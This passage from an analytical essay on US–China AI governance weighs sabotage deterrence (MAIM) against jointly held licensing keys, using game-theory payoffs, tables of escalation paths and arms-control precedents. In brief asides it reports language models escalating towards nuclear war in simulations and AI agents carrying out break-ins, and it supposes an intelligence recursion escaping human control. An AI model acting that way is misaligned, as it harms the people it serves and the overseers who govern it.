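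Blaming the race is a good reply to concerns about false alarms, since a frightened government could attack the wrong building under any arrangement. It is less convincing for failures that a state mistakes for sabotage, because openly threatening sabotage makes that mistake more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that cyber forces prepare such attacks anyway. But they compare MAIM with an unmanaged race, so their argument cannot show that MAIM is safer than a mutual veto.

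Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure that deterrence is safer than even a race, and say they cannot determine which brings the higher risk of nuclear escalation. They expect a race to raise the risk of nuclear war in several ways. AI might locate a country's nuclear weapons, making its leaders fear losing them in a first strike. Autonomous weapons might do so much damage that the victim threatens a major military response. Faster decisions would leave less time to notice a mistake or use a hotline. Deterrence could postpone these dangers by slowing AI development, but it would add the risk that sabotage itself escalates.

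They also expect deterrence to be temporary, because better algorithms and distributed training will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for frontier work. They consider escalation quite plausible if the rivals are still threatening each other by then.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation, and they use a simple game to explain why it is possible. In the version they ascribe to supporters of racing, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring domination. A state now gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, though it still does better to race if the rival races. They intend only the order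 of these numbers to matter, and with that order each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. MAIM is meant to change those expectations by making a race look futile, and a mutual veto by letting each state see that its rival is holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit, however, that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing such agreements.

Wargames offer little help in choosing between these views, so any ranking of the two arrangements by their risk of war rests on argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had language models play governments in a simulated conflict and found worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation. The simulation tested the use of AI to make military decisions, not attacks on AI projects. The tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes involve such attacks, but they are too few to settle the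 question.

Such a ranking is also easy to reverse. Suppose a sabotage standoff produces two serious crises a year, and one in a hundred crises leads to war. Suppose a mutual veto produces one breakout every twenty years, and one in five breakouts leads to war. The yearly risk of war is then about 2 per cent in the standoff and 1 per cent under the veto. But if half of all breakouts led to war, the risk under the veto would rise to 2.5 per cent.

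The early stages are easier to compare. Most of the paths from a mutual veto to conflict begin with idle chips or a broken promise, so the governments can negotiate over these before anyone is hurt. The times in the table are rough judgements.

| Path | Trigger | First harm | Reversibility | Time for diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sabotage standoff** | | | | |
| False alarm | A harmless project looks like a race to superintelligence | A disrupted project or a destroyed data centre | Often reversible after a cyberattack, rarely after a missile strike | Only before the attack |
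| Failure taken for an attack | An unexplained fault, or an intrusion that no government ordered | Lost training time | Reversible until the owner retaliates | Days to weeks, if the owner waits for an investigation |
| Attack that spreads | Sabotage of a shared building, network or power supply | Failures at banks, hospitals and other users | Partly reversible, though some data may be lost for good | Hours to days |
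| Retaliation against other assets | A real or suspected attack | Damage to factories, ports or satellites | Slow and expensive to repair | Days to weeks between blows |
| Strike before hardening | Work on a bunker or much stronger defences | A disabled or destroyed project | Rarely reversible | Until the defences are ready |
| **Mutual veto** | | | | |
| Deadlock over a licence | A refusal to sign | Idle chips and a shrinking lead | Reversible with a signature | Weeks to months, while the locks hold |
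| Accidental lapse | A signature that fails to arrive | Idle chips | Reversible with a signature | Days |
| Sudden withdrawal | An announcement that a state is leaving | Loss of the veto and inspections | Reversible if the state returns before it finishes a run | The notice period, if the state observes it |
| Disputed violation | Missing reports or unexplained power use | Suspended licences and inspections | Reversible unless a hidden run finishes first | Weeks to months |
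| Breakout | Removed locks or a newly discovered hidden run | Loss of control over the run | Irreversible once copies of the model have spread | Days to a few months, depending on how far the run has got |

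## Whether formal keys could grow out of a sabotage standoff

The United States and China could start by threatening each other's AI projects and later move to licensing them together. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway toward cooperation", meaning that a standoff could gradually turn into an enforceable agreement. They argue that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless each can detect a violation and stop it. The spying, sabotage plans and talks that make up MAIM would give both states an early version of these abilities, and the threat of sabotage could push a reluctant state into a deal that benefits both.

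Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that the standoff might end in a joint project. Once AI has made countries richer and eased the tension between them, states could begin a slow intelligence recursion, the activity MAIM is supposed to prevent, under the supervision of several governments. The states would tolerate little risk and negotiate how to share the benefits. As a standard for risk, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who during the Manhattan Project would accept at most a three in a million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They expect a recursion at full speed to escape human control, so the supervising governments would need some way to halt it between stages. Keys would suit that purpose, with a new licence for each stage, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't say who would hold them.

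Scher and colleagues start with a ban but allow for a similar outcome. One of their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions is a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution.

### Six steps from threats to keys

No proposal describes the whole route from a sabotage standoff to formal keys. The sequence below combines parts of several proposals, ordered by how much each part would require of a state.

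| Step | What each state gains | What it gives up | What could stop the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit restraint | Fewer attacks, without negotiations | Its most alarming projects | Neither state can tell restraint from secrecy |
| Declared red lines | A warning before its rival attacks | The freedom to bluff or to keep its rival guessing | Disagreement over what the lines mean |
| Agreed vulnerability | Confidence that it could still stop its rival's project | Some protection for its own data centres | Threats from thieves, terrorists or other countries |
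| Inspections | Evidence that its spies can't get | Secrets that would help a thief or an attacker | Fear that inspectors will misuse what they learn |
| Joint off-switches | A way to halt a run without attacking it | Sole control over its own data centres | Weak hardware, or fear that the rival will misuse the switch |
| Keys | A veto before a run starts | The freedom to train above the threshold | A leading state that refuses to share control |

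A state could quickly declare a red line and soon afterwards ignore it. Inspections are harder to undo, because inspectors remember what they saw in a data centre. Off-switches and keys depend on hardware that may take years to develop, so governments would have to start developing it during the early steps.

By late November 2026 the two governments had not publicly declared any red lines. Scher and colleagues would begin with confidence-building measures, such as the existing dialogue and incident channel, because they see no political will yet for their full agreement.

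Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to keep moving because a state that wants more capable AI can lower the risk of sabotage by being more open about its projects. If the company in California wanted to double the size of its data centre, Washington might let Chinese inspectors visit, since an attack would do far more harm than the visit. But a state can also lower the risk by hardening its projects, which reduces its need for inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, so inspections look cheap by comparison. If better algorithms let a frontier project fit into a small bunker, hardening would become cheaper than inspections and the process could stop at the third step.

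Moving to formal keys is hardest for the leading state, because an equal veto would let a weaker rival block the training runs that keep it ahead.

### Cooperation as a repeated game

Game theory offers a way to test whether two rivals would keep an agreement that no higher authority enforces. In the standard model, each state decides every year whether to respect the limits or cheat. Each gets *R* if both respect them and *P* if both cheat, while a state that cheats alone gets *T*. Each state respects the limits until the other cheats, and cheats every year after that.

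The other important number is the weight *δ* that a state gives to next year compared with this year. It is close to 1 for a patient state that expects the game to continue, and close to 0 for a state that cares only about the present. A state that always cooperates gets

*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *δ*).

A state that cheats gets *T* once and *P* every year afterwards, which is worth

*T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*).

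Cooperation is at least as good as cheating if

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 10, *R* = 6 and *P* = 2, the required weight is 4/8, or 0.5. Two states that value next year at least half as much as this year can therefore keep the agreement without trusting each other. Raising *T* to 100 increases the required weight to 94/98, or about 0.96.

Frequent checks make cooperation easier because they shorten each round, which is the time a state can cheat before the other responds. A state that gives next year a weight of 0.7 would cheat for a *T* of 100 if checks were yearly. The same state gives next month a weight of about 0.97, so monthly checks would be enough to deter it, as long as a month of cheating gains only a twelfth as much as a year of it.

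### If one cheat can end the game

The formula holds only if the cheater faces the other state's response. A state that secretly built a superintelligence and used it to dominate its rival would never face one. If that state gets 10 every year from then on, cheating is worth 10/(1 − *δ*), while cooperation is worth 6/(1 − *δ*). Cheating is better for every value of *δ*, because a more patient state also values a permanent victory more.

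The original result would hold again if the rival could always halt the secret run before it produced a superintelligence. The cheater would then gain at most a temporary advantage before both states returned to *P*.

In practice, no method of stopping a run is certain to work. Let *q* be the chance that the rival stops the cheat, and suppose that the outcome is permanent either way. The cheater can then expect an average of (1 − *q*)*T* + *qP* a year, so cooperation holds if

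*q* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

This is the same fraction as before, but it now measures the rival's ability to stop a cheat instead of the cheater's patience. The condition is the racer's inequality with mutual restraint in place of abstaining alone. With *T* = 10 the rival must be able to stop half of all cheats, and with *T* = 100 it must stop 96 per cent. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that an agreement on superintelligence needs some means of stopping violations. But if governments believe the prize is enormous, neither sabotage nor a lock on the chips is likely to be reliable enough.

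*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues against racing to superintelligence on the grounds that winning would be worth much less than it seems. A superintelligence powerful enough to defeat every rival would also tempt those rivals to attack before it was finished, would be unusually hard to control, and would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. In the paper's game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets nothing, so a state does worse by racing when its rival holds back. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. The paper concludes that an agreement could work with far from perfect verification, and that the fear of war might be enough to enforce it.

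By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any treaty not backed by a threat of force. The disagreement is mostly about how leaders would rate a victory, and *The Manhattan Trap* includes an example in which they would race. The United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling its own superintelligence, but sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, racing carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster and waiting carries a 20 per cent risk. A sabotage threat or a key that cut China's chance of success to 5 per cent would make waiting the better choice. Leaders who are optimistic about controlling AI therefore need more assurance that their rival can be stopped than leaders who fear AI.

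### What inspectors could tell an attacker

Inspections are the biggest obstacle in the sequence, because the information that proves compliance can also guide an attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but if it reveals too much, the monitoring state may do better by using the information against its rival than by keeping the agreement. The states can't make a deal when any monitoring thorough enough to deter cheating would also reveal too much.

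For example, China might insist on an 80 per cent chance of detecting a secret American run. The United States might refuse any monitoring that gave China more than a 30 per cent chance of crippling its AI industry in a surprise attack.

| Monitoring | Chance of detecting a secret run | Chance that an attack succeeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies | 40% | 20% | China refuses |
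| Inspectors with free access | 90% | 50% | The United States refuses |
| Sealed devices that report only violations | 80% | 25% | Both accept |

These figures are invented, and the hard part is building a device that belongs in the last row.

Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring reveals nothing useful to an attacker, a deal is possible no matter how strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, cheating only returns the two states to the race they would have had anyway, and until then both have saved the cost of racing. Their main model lets only one state arm, but in an online appendix they show that the main results still hold when both can. The argument requires each state to remain as able to respond as it was before the deal. If China had abandoned its sabotage plans and its own frontier projects, an American breakout would leave it worse off than if it had never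 signed.

Iraq shows how badly inspections can go wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq gave up its weapons of mass destruction but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Saddam obstructed inspectors to protect himself, but senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

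An AI inspector would need to know where the chips are, how they are connected, what software manages them, and how power and cooling reach them. A saboteur would want the same information, and in a MAIM standoff the host would be giving it to a state that had already threatened sabotage.

How much this matters depends on the site and the kind of attack. Satellites already show where the largest data centres are, so an inspector's visit would add little to a plan for a missile strike. A visit could help much more with a cyberattack or with any attack on a small site that the rival had not yet found.

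The choice of limit matters too. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on producing nuclear material is easier to check than a ban on making bombs from it. Enrichment plants are large, few and slow, while bombs can be made quickly on many military bases. In AI, chip factories and large data centres are more like enrichment plants, and research on algorithms is more like bomb-making.

They also note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less intrusive monitoring than a limit of zero, since a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides have many. By the same reasoning, two states that licensed each other's frontier runs might manage with less intrusive inspections than the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would require, because a small hidden run would add little to what both already had. This reasoning would reassure only a government whose main fear is falling behind.

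Inspections would also burden some countries more than others. Coe and Vaynman argue that a country with a free press, whose relevant sites belong to civilian companies, has fewer secrets to lose than a closed country with government-run sites. American companies would worry about trade secrets. Beijing would too, and might also fear what inspectors could learn about its military and internal security.

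*The Manhattan Trap* suggests that states could keep the risk small by training superintelligence and military AI in separate data centres. It predicts that superintelligence projects will be easy to tell apart from civilian AI because they need the largest data centres, but concedes that distributed training or better algorithms could change this. OpenAI's rapid reassignment of chips in August 2026 is another reason for doubt. Companies would have to keep the work separate on purpose, even when mixing it was cheaper.

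### Checks that reveal only a verdict

The United States and the Soviet Union once solved a similar problem. In the early 1980s, they were negotiating over medium-range missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could not track reliably. Washington proposed inspections at any time and place. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept them either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

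In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed close monitoring of a single production site, including a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Coe and Vaynman attribute the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to this narrower approach and to Soviet leaders changing their minds about the danger of inspections.

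The security processors described earlier could play a similar role by certifying, without revealing the code, that a run stayed below a FLOP limit. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and suggest using AI systems as inspectors, though they call the idea speculative. An AI inside the data centre would read the code and commands, then report only whether the project complied. Human inspectors can't do this as safely, because they may remember or leak what they read.

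Confidential checks would do more to prevent theft than attacks. The rival would not see the code, but it would still know which building held the chips. Both states would also have to trust the AI inspector. The host might fear the inspector was a spy, and the rival might fear that the host had tampered with it or learned how to fool it. After the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, a government would have good reason to hesitate before letting a foreign AI read the code of its most advanced models.

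A verdict without supporting details could also be hard to act on. If the device reported only that a violation had occurred, China would have no evidence to show other countries, and the United States would not know what specific claim to answer. This is a smaller problem for a licence based on FLOP than for MAIM's main red line, which requires much more judgement.

Governments must also want such checks enough to accept the burden. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged that states were probably less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a low priority, but that this could change as the dangers became more pressing. By 2026 AI had been on the agenda at two presidential meetings, though neither produced an agreement on inspections.

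Skipping inspections would be risky. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the difficulty of verifying limits on AI with that of the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty with no verification system. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years.

Inspections could also increase the demand for hardening, since a state has more reason to protect a data centre that its rival has inspected. If the locks on the chips had proved reliable, the rival might tolerate better defences against thieves and third countries. Until then, it would probably want the data centre to remain vulnerable.

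### The road to the ABM Treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues use the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as their model for rivals agreeing to remain vulnerable to each other. The treaty originally allowed each superpower two defended areas with up to 100 interceptor missiles each, far too few to stop a full attack.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet atomic test. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 brought them close to war, and they set up a hotline the next year. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would only lead both sides to build more missiles. Kosygin disagreed, saying that defensive weapons save lives. The two governments planned to open talks in 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them until November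 1969, and the talks then took two and a half years.

Fear of nuclear war was only one of the things that made the treaty possible. A proposed freeze on nuclear forces had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman think the later talks succeeded because satellites had improved enough to check compliance without inspectors. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union together. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the search for stability can't by itself explain the superpowers' negotiations, which also helped them contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. If these accounts are right, then to reach an agreement on AI, Washington and Beijing would need reasons beyond a sabotage standoff, such as a shared interest in keeping the most dangerous AI out of other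 hands.

The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States left in 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller states, such as North Korea, that had never been party to it. An agreement to leave data centres vulnerable could fail for the same reason, as Iran's drone attacks in the Gulf suggest.

The ABM Treaty is a precedent only for the third of the six steps. It gave neither superpower any control over the other's missiles. The superpowers had reached the fourth step by the time of the INF Treaty, which came 15 years later and nearly four decades after the first Soviet bomb. It was the first of their nuclear arms treaties with extensive inspections on each other's territory. They never gave each other off-switches or keys.

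A superpower could have responded to new missile defences by adding warheads, but AI may leave much less time to answer a breach, and a successful cheat might leave no chance to respond at all. The superpowers also gave up little in 1972, because missile defences were expensive and worked poorly, whereas AI companies need their defences every day. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up in nuclear missiles by the time it signed, but the United States would be accepting limits on AI while it was still ahead.

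### Keys backed by force

States could also keep both methods. Keys would settle ordinary cases, and the threat of force would discourage anyone from breaking the locks.

Scher and colleagues combine a formal agreement with the threat of sabotage. Members of their coalition would respond to a violation with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, and could disrupt the project if those failed. Most of their measures to limit the spread of AI chips target countries outside the agreement. This could work well against a small country, because the United States and China together control most of what a frontier project needs. But if one of those two broke the rules, it could block any joint punishment, and the other would have to act alone, as it would under MAIM.

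How much force an agreement needs depends on how quickly a state could break out of it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan allows a fairly quick breakout because it leaves existing chips in use. If states instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a new project might need a decade or more, and sanctions would have time to work. With only three months' warning, a government would have to consider an attack almost immediately. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning to keep the economic benefits of AI.

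MSADS has more stages between a refusal and an attack. The international organization that controls most frontier compute could first cut a violator off from the most advanced models, then from all advanced models, and finally from much of its computing power. If that failed, a large enough minority of members could use the shared off-switch. As a last resort, a single state could strike a data centre, including one run by the organization itself if someone had taken it over.

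The early penalties are useful because they hurt the violator without destroying anything. But they work only if the organization already controls most of the compute, so the United States and China would have to give up far more than under a two-state veto. Letting each state decide when to strike also brings back the danger of false alarms. A government could wrongly conclude that its rival had taken over the organization, then attack the organization's data centres.

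### Whether sabotage plans support consent or corrode it

The repeated game can also show what happens if states keep their ability to sabotage each other after they sign an agreement. The payoffs are still 10 for cheating, 6 for cooperation and 2 for mutual cheating. In this version, successful sabotage reduces a state's payoff for the year to 2 but does not end the agreement. The table gives the weight a state must put on next year to keep cooperating.

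| Chance that sabotage hits a cheater | Chance that it hits a state that complies | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

If sabotage hits only cheaters, a state gains no more by cheating than by cooperating, so even one that cares only about the present will comply. If sabotage hits complying states just as often, it makes the agreement no easier to keep, and both states lose projects for nothing. Keeping the threat of sabotage therefore supports consent only to the extent that each state believes it will be safe if it complies.

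That belief is easier to maintain with some weapons than with others. The superpowers kept thousands of nuclear missiles throughout the life of the ABM Treaty without undermining it, partly because keeping the missiles ready did not require secret access to the other side's territory. The treaty also barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance. An AI agreement could likewise forbid interference with the meters, locks and signing systems.

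Cyber sabotage is different because it usually needs preparation inside the target. To be ready to stop an American training run, Chinese hackers might have to break into the data centre months in advance and leave malicious code there. If American engineers found the code, they could not be sure whether it was meant to stop a breakout, steal the model or disable the licensing system. Washington might then expel the inspectors and harden the site, and Beijing could take both as signs of a breakout, much as American officials misread Iraq's obstruction.

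The two governments could promise to keep out of each other's licensed data centres and rely on conventional weapons as the final threat. This would remove a constant source of suspicion, but it would also remove the mildest ways of stopping a breakout. A government that discovered broken locks would have fewer options between a protest and a missile strike. Neither government could prove that it had removed all its hidden code from the other's systems, so each would have to keep searching its own systems.
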